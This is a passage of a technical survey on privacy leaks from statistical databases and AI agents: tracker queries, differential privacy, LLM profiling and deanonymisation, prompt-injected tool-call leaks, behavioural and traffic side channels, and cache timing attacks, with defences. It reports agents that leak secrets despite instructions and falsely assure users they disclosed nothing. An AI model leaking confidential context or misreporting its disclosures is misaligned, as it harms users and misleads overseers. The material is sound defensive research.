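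This method needs a new pair of groups for each target. The paper's main result is that one medium-sized group, which it calls a general tracker, works for everybody. The seven men will do. To find the pay of any group C that is too small to ask about, the questioner asks for the total pay of everyone who is in C or is a man, and then of everyone who is in C or is a woman. The two totals together count every employee once and the members of C twice. Subtracting the pay of all twelve people therefore leaves the pay of C. For Dodd, the sum is

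$119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

If the smallest permitted group has k members out of n, and the largest has n − k, any group with between 2k and n − 2k members can serve as a tracker. No group qualifies once k exceeds a quarter of n, but a variant that uses two groups still works for k up to a third of n. With k that high, the database would refuse questions about any group smaller than a third of the staff, which would make it nearly useless. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a result by Jan Schlörer that, when the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups can serve as trackers.

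Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot give exact statistics on arbitrary groups and also keep individual values completely secret. One solution is to divide the staff into fixed blocks and answer only about whole blocks, so that combining answers can isolate a block but never a person. This would suit the payroll agent, except that Denning and colleagues assumed the data stays the same throughout the questioning, and a payroll changes every month. If one person leaves a block between March and April and nobody else's pay changes, the difference between the block's two monthly totals is that person's salary.

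The other option is to make the answers slightly wrong. Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* lists added noise among the ways to protect individuals.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turned the addition of noise into a guarantee with a number attached. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised method of answering questions, M, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of answers R,

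Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R].

This means that changing one person's record can make any answer at most e^ε times as likely as before. In its slides, NIST compares the real world with one in which the person lives in a cabin off the grid, and says the results should look nearly the same in both. It describes ε as an upper bound on the potential harm to privacy. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accuracy.

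Suppose an observer knows everyone else's records and thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee has a certain diagnosis. One reply can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, and the table shows the highest probability the observer could then assign to the diagnosis. The usual method of protecting an answer adds random noise, whose average size is the most that one record can change the answer, divided by ε. The last column shows the average error this causes in a payroll total. It assumes that the company counts any salary above £100,000 as £100,000, so one record can change the total by at most £100,000.

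| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability, starting from 50% | Average error in a total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | £1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | £100,000 |
| 2.2 | 9 times | 90% | £45,000 |
| 5 | 148 times | 99% | £20,000 |

An error of £100,000 is 0.25% of the £40 million payroll of a company with 1,000 employees, but half the payroll of a five-person department that earns £200,000 in total. The noise is the same size in both cases because it depends on how much one record can change the total, not on how many records there are. An agent could use such answers to plan the whole company's budget, but not to correct individual payslips.

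The noise also makes subtraction unreliable. If the agent subtracts one total from another, each with ε = 1, the salary it calculates will be wrong by £150,000 on average. Asking again and averaging the replies would reduce the error, but the guarantee allows for this, because two replies with ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined ε of at most ε₁ + ε₂.

ε therefore suits a short secret better than a limit on bits does. How much a noisy total can reveal about any one employee depends on ε, not on the length of the number. A company that wanted to keep an outsider from becoming 90% sure of a diagnosis, starting from even odds, could set a lifetime budget just below 2.2. At 0.1 per reply, that would allow 21 replies that drew on the employee's record, which is very few for an agent that asks questions all day. After that, the company would have to stop answering, add more noise or accept a weaker guarantee.

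NIST reports that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy successfully. It also published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), to help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody could re-identify a person in a database. The label "differentially private" gives little information on its own, because the definition has several variants with different parameters. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains five variants relevant to the 2020 census.

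Differential privacy, even with a very small ε, does not stop anyone from guessing an employee's pay from their job title. It limits only what the employee's own record adds to the results, and the link between titles and pay would show up even if that record were left out.

### Permitted text

Language models can draw conclusions of this kind from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users. The researchers read the comments and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. They then gave the comments to nine models. The best, GPT-4, matched 85.5% of the researchers' 1,066 more certain labels with its first guess, and 95.2% within three guesses. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne based on a complaint about waiting at a junction to make a "hook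 turn", a manoeuvre common there.

The scores measure agreement with the researchers' labels, which the researchers had not checked with the users. Accuracy also varied, from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, which had only 40 labels. Even so, the study was an early sign that withholding a fact from a model is not enough if the model can infer it from other text.

Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which removed the places, names, dates, ages and sums of money that it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best on the easiest labels, where the user had more or less stated the fact, and accuracy dropped from 85% to 44%. On the hardest labels, of which there were few, it dropped only from 69% to 62%. Most of the clues in the hard cases were turns of phrase and local knowledge, which a tool that looks for names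 and numbers does not remove.

Later work used agents for this task. The 2025 paper *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* describes one such system, AutoProfiler, which also used GPT-4. The paper reports that it inferred an average of 86 attributes for each Reddit user, with accuracies between 85% and 100%.

Picking one person out of 89,000 takes only 16.4 bits of information, and a city, a profession and a former employer can supply much of that. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could identify people from such details. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, and used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then identified 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for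 25 and declined to guess for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They set the system to guess only when it was confident enough for 99% of its guesses to be right. It found 45.1% of the accounts, whereas a method adapted from earlier work on film ratings found 0.1%.

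Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts in public are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. Two of their other tests give more cautious estimates. The first used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before release. The agent identified 9 of 33 scientists and got two wrong, as far as the researchers could judge by hand. The second matched Reddit users only by their opinions of films, and it worked much better when more of these permitted details were available. With 90% of guesses correct, the system found 3.1% of the users who had discussed one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

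A payroll agent can collect such details through its tools. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents can finish an ordinary task without disclosing a sensitive conclusion that can be drawn only by combining several tool results. In one background check, two models chose the same tools and received the same records. GPT-5.4 reported only that the records matched the person's identity. Qwen3-32B also completed the task but added that the records pointed to time in custody and a court outcome. GPT-5.4 had the same evidence in its context, and the score does not show whether it had drawn that conclusion.

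### Facts left out of training

The clues can also be in a model's training data rather than its context. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, tests whether a model can recover a fact that developers have removed from its training data if hints remain scattered through other documents. In the main experiment, the researchers gave five cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 statements of distance or direction between these cities and known ones. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances were slightly inaccurate. No statement named a hidden city. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning.

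In another task, the model was trained on individual coin tosses. In 22 of 24 runs, the researchers could tell from its answers whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, although telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. GPT-3.5 mostly did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its context than after training on the full set, though it was not allowed to reason step by step.

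These datasets were built for the experiments and contained thousands of clues about each simple fact, and the model already knew a lot about Paris. It failed on some of the more complex mathematical functions. In 2024, the researchers thought models were unlikely to infer facts this way in situations that matter for safety. Models have improved a lot since then, so that judgement needs retesting. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a related ability in GPT-4o. After training on descriptions of invented chatbots, it could infer from sample replies which chatbot had produced them, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not.

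A company that trains a model on its own documents should therefore count the training data as information the agent has received. If the model was trained on years of budgets and rotas, it still depends on the salaries even if the salary table was deleted before training. A search of the agent's context would not reveal this dependence.

### Random keys and facts about people

Inference from totals, posts or training data doesn't work on the payment key, because software generated the key at random. Refusals can reveal facts about the company's account but almost nothing about the key itself. However, a password that a person made up may contain a birthday or a child's name, so a good profile of its owner would help someone guess it.

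Salaries, diagnoses, the names behind anonymous accounts and many facts about organisations leave traces in other data. Hiding the record of such a fact removes the best source but leaves the others. A refusal can be one of them. If a system refuses to open a folder on the purchase of a named competitor, but would reply "not found" if the folder didn't exist, the refusal may reveal the most valuable fact in the folder, which is that the company is considering the purchase. The company can't control some sources, such as what an employee posts online, but it can decide which ones the agent is able to combine. An agent that handles employee leave records and can also search the web may be able to identify the person in an anonymous case, even if neither source does so alone.

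## Experiments on what tool calls and choices reveal about an agent's context

A payroll agent that has to know about an employee's medical leave to do its job can leak that fact by copying it into a message or a tool call. It can also leak the fact through its choices, if someone can watch what it does next.

### Secrets copied into messages and tool calls

In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) measured the simplest kind of leak. They put a secret string in one of an agent's tools, told the agent to keep it confidential, and counted a leak only if the exact string appeared in a message the attacker could see. They built ten agents from six openly available models and gave each one simulated email, notes, a calendar and file storage. They then tried 14 kinds of attack in 20 scenarios that varied which tool held the secret and which held the attacker's planted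 text.

All ten agents leaked the secret. A plain request for it worked 1–7% of the time on most of them, and 39% on the largest Llama model. The attacks raised these rates by factors of 1.3 to 8. Five defences, which either separated untrusted text or tried to filter out attacks, cut the attackers' success by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but the worst agent still leaked in 24% of trials.

Those models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but one comparison in the study is more relevant today. Evertz and colleagues first put the secret in a model's instructions and gave the model no tools, then moved the secret into a single tool that the model could read. The leak rate rose from 14.6% to 20.3% for the smaller of two Llama models, and from 22.4% to 63.0% for the larger. Keeping a secret out of the agent's starting context therefore does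 not protect it if the agent can fetch it. A credential broker avoids this problem because it uses the key without ever returning it to the agent.

Later studies looked at the arguments of tool calls, the values an agent fills in when it uses a tool. Agents put too much in them even when nobody is attacking. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave 20 everyday requests to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Between 81% and 88% of the calls contained private details that the tool did not need. One weather query included a full street address and "cardiology appointment at 2pm", although the tool needed only the city name. Explicit instructions to protect privacy lowered the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

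An attacker can make this worse with a plausible memo. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave five DeepSeek and Claude models an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool call to draft a product offer. In most sessions a memo claimed, with varying insistence, that the call had to include these details. The study treated all four as forbidden, and in 90 of the 120 sessions the model saw a privacy policy that forbade them.

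Half of the sessions leaked, and the leaking calls contained an average of 3.25 of the four values. Firmer rules helped, but not equally for every model:

| Privacy rule the model received | Sessions that leaked, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 |
| Do not send these four fields | 14 |
| Do not send them, whatever any memo claims | 8 |

All eight leaks under the strictest rule came from the three Claude models, while the two DeepSeek models stopped leaking. The ranking of models deserves little weight, because each combination of memo and rule ran only once per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest leak rate, 5 of 24 sessions, but the researchers could extract a usable call from only 14 of its replies and looked for leaks only in those. They captured the calls without sending them, so the study measures only what agents tried to disclose.

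Reading the agent's prose would have missed many of these leaks. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never wrote that they were making an exception to the policy. *Silent Egress* (2026) similarly uses network traffic to measure leaks, because data can leave in a tool call while the agent's written answer shows no sign of a leak.

In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested malicious tools whose names and descriptions lead an agent to pass its context to them as an argument. When the target was the user's request, an agent running on the small model Qwen-3-8B picked such a tool for 92% of simulated users and passed the request on almost word for word. It picked the tool 89% of the time when the target was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of installed tools, but passed on less complete copies. The descriptions also worked on six other models,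 which picked the tool in 56% to 85% of cases. In a separate test, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, picked the tool 22 times out of 100. Four detectors that read tool descriptions missed at least 97% of the malicious ones.

Checking a tool call's arguments before the call is sent works better than asking the model to be careful. Li and Xu's software deletes private details from the arguments or makes them vaguer, such as by replacing an address with a city. On 307 calls, it reduced unnecessary exposure, weighted by how sensitive each detail is, by 81% to 92%, and the calls still worked. However, its detector recognised only 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the researchers' benchmark.

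*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested a similar check with four models from 2026 on 120 travel, shopping and healthcare tasks. For each value in a call, the check sends it, withholds it or asks the user. With the check, the rate of unauthorised release fell from 84% to 9% on standard tasks and from 76% to 6% on high-risk ones. A privacy instruction alone lowered the rate to about 4%, but agents completed only about 72% of their tasks, compared with 97% under the check. The 97% assumes that a simulated user approves every value the task needs.

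All of these checks need a value to inspect, and they have less to inspect when the private fact is spread over several harmless-looking messages. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that read a company's documents and search the web, and tests what someone could infer from the search queries alone. It finds that such an agent can leak private documents piece by piece even though each query looks benign.

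### Choosing the option that matches the secret

A secret can also affect a tool call without appearing in it. Dong and colleagues tested for this by changing only the customer's income, between $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000, while telling the models not to use it. Nearly every pair of calls with different incomes differed somewhere, but so did every pair with the same income, because the models varied their wording. These differences were therefore not evidence of a leak. The product tier, the field that mattered, was "standard" in all 60 calls. When the researchers allowed the models to match the tier to the income, the income could be identified from the tier every time, a leak of 1.585 bits (log₂ 3). The test could therefore detect an influence on the tier, and it found none when the models were told not to use the income.

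Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, found a very large influence in a different setting. Their agents browsed two websites in one session and had a standing instruction not to tell any website about the user's other accounts or personal details. On the first site, the agent learned a private fact during an ordinary task, such as looking up the user's role in a trade union. On the second site, it had to register the user for a community event, either through one of several organisations, including the union, or through a general option that named none. Neither site contained planted instructions, and the general option always completed the task.

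The experiment covered 20 kinds of secret, 100 tasks and six models. In 61.1% of 7,630 sessions, the agent chose the option that matched the secret, so the second site's log recorded it. Two controls show that the secret caused this. Agents chose the option matching a given secret only 1.2% of the time when the user had a different secret. Agents that had skipped the first site chose the general option in 87.2% of sessions, compared with 31.2% for agents that had visited it.

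In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its memory that it would not share what it had learned, but it leaked the secret in 57% of them. In about a third of all sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user in its final report that it had disclosed nothing personal. Agents rarely revealed the user's bank or health provider, but they usually revealed an occupation or a subscription tier.

The wording of the second task probably contributed. It often asked for the resources "most relevant" to the user, or for whichever route applied to them, which conflicts with the privacy instruction. The sites were also simple and artificial. Still, real users often give conflicting instructions, and the site's owner learns the fact whichever instruction the agent was trying to follow.

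*SPILLage* (2026) distinguishes oversharing through text, such as search queries and form entries, from oversharing through behaviour, such as clicks and filter selections. A text filter can catch only the first kind. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the study found that web agents overshare about five times as much through actions as through typed text.

### Six signals in an agent's web requests

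In the *AgentTell* experiment, the options were already on the page. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an attacker could learn by designing the options. The attacker gets a link to their own site into a web page that the agent reads. The site offers material on several topics. The agent requests whatever suits its task, and the attacker reads the site's log. The attacker cannot see the user's question or the agent's traffic to other sites, and never asks the agent to send anything private.

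Liang and colleagues compared six signals that such a log can contain. In each test, the attacker had to tell which of four topics the agent was working on, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the table, k is the number of addresses or counts the attacker can tell apart, m is the number of items the agent fetches in some order, and b is the number of time intervals or size ranges. The last column covers only the trials that produced a signal.

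| Signal | What the log shows | Theoretical capacity | Trials with a signal | Topic correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether a request arrives | 1 bit | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Choice | Which address the agent requests | log₂ k bits | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Count | How many requests it makes | log₂ k bits | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| Order | The order of its requests | log₂ m! bits | 94.1% | 67.9% |
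| Timing | How long it waits | log₂ b bits | 87.3% | 58.6% |
| Size | How much data it fetches | log₂ b bits | 41.5% | 62.4% |

Telling four topics apart takes 2 bits, so presence needed two rounds. The other signals could in theory reveal both bits in one round, but in practice the amount they revealed varied widely. Assuming wrong readings were spread evenly over the other three topics, a choice revealed about 1.6 bits and a timing signal about 0.4.

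The weaker signals depend on how the agent's software makes requests. Network delays blur the timing, parallel requests arrive out of order, and a cache can absorb repeated requests, which makes the count unreliable. Size works only if the agent fetches part of a file, and agents often fetched the whole file. Choice avoids most of these problems because the requested address directly reflects what the agent chose to read. It also needed the fewest requests, at one per test.

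Liang and colleagues call these behavioural covert channels, although the agent is not trying to send anything. In more usual terminology, they are side channels that an attacker has set up.

### Recovering questions and profiles

A single choice reveals only a broad topic. With 16 topics to choose from instead of four, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 50%. When the topics overlapped in meaning, it fell from 62% to 13%. Liang and colleagues therefore built SNOOP, a system that starts with broad subjects and narrows them over several choices. If the agent leaves and comes back, SNOOP resumes where it left off. Finally, a language model writes a question that fits the agent's choices.

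The experiments tested SNOOP on two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenHands, and two research agents, IterResearch and Open Deep Research. Each ran with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The private material was 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns of conversation with 26 personas. For the personas, the attacker also tried to recover facts such as where they lived and what their jobs were.

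The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision, P, is the share of the attacker's findings that are right. Recall, R, is the share of the true facts that the attacker found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Liang and colleagues give half marks for near misses, such as "endocrine disease" for type 2 diabetes. Suppose a person's profile contains four facts and the attacker reports five, of which three are right, one is a near miss and one is wrong. Precision is 3.5/5, or 0.70, recall is 3.5/4, or 0.875, and F1 is 0.78. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an attacker cannot do well by listing every possible disease.

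SNOOP's average F1 was 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions, 0.79 for those in the conversations and 0.80 for the personas' profiles. It needed about six rounds of choices for each question. A score of 0.89 means that the attacker recovered most of a question's main concepts, not its exact wording. SNOOP was worse at working out what the user wanted to do with those concepts, such as compare them or get a recommendation. It got this right for 70% of the StackExchange questions.

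SNOOP relies on a language model, which might simply have guessed plausible questions. To check this, Liang and colleagues replaced the agent's real choices with random ones and changed nothing else. F1 on the StackExchange questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10 for the one agent and model they tested this way, so almost all of the recovered information came from the choices.

The experiment's design makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The 0.89 excludes attempts in which the attacker got no usable choices, and counting those as zero would lower it to about 0.84. More importantly, the researchers ran the agents beforehand, noted which pages they visited early in each task, and put their links on about 2,600 of those pages. An ordinary attacker would not know where to put the links. The experiment is strong evidence of how much an agent's choices reveal once it reaches a hostile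 site, but it does not estimate how often agents would reach one.

### Why inspecting content did not help

Liang and colleagues repeated the attack with four defences in place. Spotlighting marks web text as untrusted before the model reads it. Firewalls filters what goes into and out of tools. Task Shield blocks actions that do not serve the user's task. FIDES tracks labels on data. None lowered an F1 score by more than 0.03. They reduced the share of attempts that produced usable choices by at most 7 percentage points.

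The agents' requests revealed what they were working on but contained nothing for a filter to find. The attacker had written every address on the site, so none contained the user's words, and following a relevant link served the user's task. When the researchers instead planted instructions telling the same agents to send out a secret verbatim, only 0.38% of attempts succeeded.

The result for FIDES is expected, since its proof does not cover what an agent's choices reveal. LLMbda's stricter labels would close this channel by marking the choice itself as secret. But a research agent has its confidential question in context from the start, so all its choices would be marked secret. A tool that accepts only public data would then reject every request, and the agent could not open any web pages.

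### Fetching everything and choosing in private

Liang and colleagues propose a countermeasure that lets the agent keep browsing but separates what it fetches from what it wants:

1. When the agent opens a page, the software downloads everything the page links to, whatever the user's question is.
2. The agent reads and chooses among the local copies, so its choices cause no outside requests.
3. If it needs something that is not in the local store, the software mixes that request with randomly chosen ones and sends them in a shuffled batch.

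In the first step, the requests depend only on the page, so they reveal nothing about which link the agent cared about. The third step is weaker because the pages the agent needs are still among those it requests.

This lowered F1 from 0.89 to 0.39 for the StackExchange questions, from 0.79 to 0.30 for the questions in conversations, and from 0.80 to 0.39 for profiles. F1 fell because precision dropped, from 0.87 to 0.29 on the StackExchange questions. Recall hardly changed on those questions, and for profiles it rose from 0.87 to 0.99. The attacker still saw nearly all the right topics, but about seven in ten of what it recovered was wrong. This improves privacy, but someone who already suspected a particular fact could still find it among the recovered concepts. The tests used the original attack, and an attacker who knew about the extra requests might find ways to discount them.

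The main drawback is extra downloading. The agents fetched 27.9 pages per StackExchange question, up from 6.5, and 26.4 per turn of conversation, up from 5.9. They also processed 1.1 to 1.3 times as much text and took about 1.3 times as long. That would be acceptable for many research tasks. The method suits reading much better than acting, though, because an agent can download every page on offer but can't register a user for an event through every organisation on a form.

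### An agent that never held the fact

In both web experiments, the agent had the private information in its context from the start or received it during the session. By the data-processing inequality, an agent that never receives a fact, or anything correlated with it, cannot reveal it through its choices. For example, when agents that had skipped the first site in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment picked a specific organisation, their choice had nothing to do with the user. Likewise, if a payment key stays with the broker, the agent's page visits cannot reveal it.

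The task, however, is always in the context, and hiding credentials and records does not protect it. Liang and colleagues set out to recover the user's question. Suppose a company asks its payroll agent to find out what notice it must give before dismissing 40 people. The agent may have no names, salaries or passwords, but the pages it opens can still reveal that the company is planning redundancies, which may be the most sensitive fact of all.

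The context also grows as the agent works, and tools often return more than the task needs. Shahriar and colleagues compared tasks that required the secret with tasks that only displayed it, such as adding up membership dues on a page that also named the union. After allowing for how often agents without the secret picked the same option, the leak rate was 70.7 percentage points when the task required the secret and 32.0 when it didn't. Most of the difference came from how often the agents recorded the secret in memory, which they did in 93.3% of sessions when they needed it and 25.5% when they didn't. Once they had recorded it, they leaked it more than 80% of the time in either case. If a tool had returned the total dues without the union's name, the agents would have had no secret to record.

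## Measurements of timing and traffic, and the cost of hiding them

The payroll agent cannot reveal a fact that never reached it through its choices, its pace or the size of its messages, because these all depend on its context. But if the payroll system takes longer to answer when an employee has a leave record, an agent with a clock can learn about the leave from the delay, even though the record never enters its context.

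### What encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation

Encryption hides the words of a conversation with a model, but not the size or timing of the packets. Most services stream their responses, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. An encrypted packet is longer than its contents by a fixed amount, so its size reveals the token's length. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Some services also use shortcuts that produce predictable text faster, and in the same year Carlini and Nasr showed that an observer could distinguish some prompts by the resulting timing alone.

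In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) ran a much broader test for Microsoft. They put 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering to each of 28 models, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and times of the encrypted packets. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and about 50% for guessing in this test. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the models. Nearly all of this performance came from packet sizes. Classifiers using timing alone scored between 58% and 85%, depending on the model.

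A real observer would be looking for a few such conversations among very many others. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target, and estimated that for 17 models an observer could find at least a fifth of the targets with no false alarms. The test was too small to support that estimate. If r is the share of targets found and f is the false-positive rate, then

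precision = r / (r + 10,000 f).

The published figures imply that each test contained about 2,340 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among them would lower the precision at r = 0.2 from 100% to 4.5%. Even if a test produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 780 (at 95% confidence), which would mean a precision of 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. Their experiment is strong evidence that a conversation's topic affects its traffic, but not that an internet provider could pick out rare conversations without also flagging many unrelated ones.

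McDonald and Bar Or told the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some others declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed piece. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and McDonald and Bar Or thought the attack was probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques. In simulations, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most models, but lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Fake packets had a similar effect on that model and doubled or tripled the traffic.

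### Agents are easier to recognise

An agent's traffic has more structure than a chatbot's. A web search produces a burst of data followed by a summary, while generating an image produces a long pause and then a large download. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the size and timing of packets sent between users and 50 specialised agents, such as one for literature searches. It identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866, and still scored above 0.80 when users could also open agents it had not been trained on. These scores don't show how many false alarms an observer would face if few people used the agents of interest.

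Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer a user's occupation from the agents they used over time. With three guesses among 12 groups of occupations, they were right for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and for 58.9% across all jobs. For 49 real people the figure was 69.1%, based on their preferences among agents. Three random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time.

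A company may run an agent on its own machines so that no AI provider sees its questions, but the agent still has to visit websites. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, considered an observer who sees which domains such an agent contacts, in what order, when, and how much data passes. The agent visited about 70 to 140 domains for each question. After seeing five examples, a language model tried to write the user's question from the observer's record.

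On 20 test questions, GPT-4 scored the reconstructions 0.77 out of 1 for having the same purpose as the original and 0.52 for naming the same specific subjects. The second score better indicates what leaked, because many research questions share a purpose such as comparing or planning. Jeong and colleagues recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits from a week of sessions by simulated users. They assumed that the observer could read domain names, which a virtual private network or the Tor network would hide. Adding decoy searches or restricting browsing to less distinctive sites made the attack 29% less effective on average.

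*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 60,000 conversations with ten models and 2,838 runs by teams of agents. From the responses alone, a classifier put prompts it had never seen into the right one of six categories 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It identified which of ten kinds of task a team was working on about 86% of the time. Without any information that depended on packet sizes, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, so making all packets the same size would not hide the task.

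Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated the leakage in bits. Telling ten models apart takes 3.32 bits, of which the sizes of packet bursts revealed 3.02 and the gaps between packets 1.68. This information overlaps, so the two figures can't be added together. All the tests were closed-world, meaning that the right answer was always among the options the classifier had trained on. Accuracy at recognising tasks fell from 83% to 52% when a classifier trained on teams in which every agent could talk to every other was tested on teams with a central planner, or the reverse.

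Companies want to use the same signals to supervise agents. *ANT* (2026) provides a traffic dataset for auditing what agents do without reading users' messages. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, this approach requires a capture point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and it gives only a probable answer. An attacker faces the same limitations, although an internet provider already has the capture point. The internet provider also sees far more than a single website does, which partly explains why timing was the least accurate of the six signals that Liang and colleagues tested from a website's log.

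An observer on the network may therefore be able to tell that the payroll agent is researching redundancies without reading any of its messages.

### Response times of a service that holds the secret

In 2003, Brumley and Boneh reconstructed a web server's private encryption key by measuring over a network how long the server took to respond. The key was random and no response contained it, but the server used it in calculations whose duration depended on the key. This is an exception to the rule that a random key is safe from inference. A broker that signs requests also calculates with its key, so it should run code whose duration doesn't depend on the key. A broker that only copies a payment key into a request doesn't need this protection, because it does no arithmetic on the key.

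Facts about people can leak in the same way. *Queuing for Secrets* (Bozzolan, Olliaro et al., 2026) studies websites that take longer to produce a private page than to refuse access to it. The operator of a hostile site can make a visitor's browser request such a page and infer from the delay whether the visitor is logged in. If the page belongs to an HIV clinic, a logged-in visitor is probably a patient.

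What depends on the secret is the service time, which is how long the request would take on an idle server. The observer can measure only the response time, which includes the effect of everyone else's requests. In the model that Bozzolan and colleagues use, where a server divides its capacity equally among waiting requests, a request with a service time of z takes on average

z / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the server's capacity in use. At ρ = 0.4, a request of 10 milliseconds takes 17 on average, and at ρ = 0.7 it takes 33. The gap between two kinds of request grows by the same factor, but random variation grows faster. On a test installation of WordPress, 100 measurements were enough to distinguish logged-in from logged-out visitors at ρ = 0.4, while at ρ = 0.7 the two sets of times still overlapped heavily. Heavy load is a poor defence, though, because an attacker can estimate it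 and correct for it. The attack that Bozzolan and colleagues built this way did better than an earlier one that compared raw times.

An agent is well placed to make such measurements because it has permission to send many queries and may be on the same network as the payroll system, where other delays add little noise to the timings.

### Prompts left in a shared cache

A model must process the whole prompt before it starts to answer. To save work, the software that runs the model keeps the results for the beginnings of recent prompts and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how this can leak information between customers. If the software looks up these results by text alone, one customer gets a faster answer when another has recently sent the same text. Someone who can guess the text can therefore time the answer to check whether anyone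 has recently sent it.

*Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) reported a timing difference of about 17.7 milliseconds in one test with the small model LLaMA-2-7B. The difference disappeared when each prompt began with something personal to the user, because the software then had no matching beginning to reuse. However, the same paper studies attacks on newer software that can reuse passages from elsewhere in a prompt. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the difference grows with the length of the shared text and vanishes under heavy load.

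Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show that moderate traffic on a server does little to hide what is in its cache. They replayed a public record of production traffic on one server, at up to half its capacity, and tested whether an observer could tell that a text of 256 tokens or more was cached. The observer's advantage is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is there minus the probability of giving that answer when it isn't. A single reading gave an advantage of at least 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

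The reading works because the time saved on a cached text also shortens the wait for every request queued behind it. On an idle server, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Those requests did not contain the text, so a defence that delays only the response that used the cache does not remove the signal. Sun and Xiao's observer needs the exact text in advance, and one reading covers only one server if the service spreads requests over several servers without regard to their caches.

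Commercial services therefore usually limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. This closes the channel between accounts, but not between people who share one, such as the customers of a reseller. A company's payroll agent and its legal department's agent may well share an account, and the payroll agent could then check a guess about a legal document it never received.

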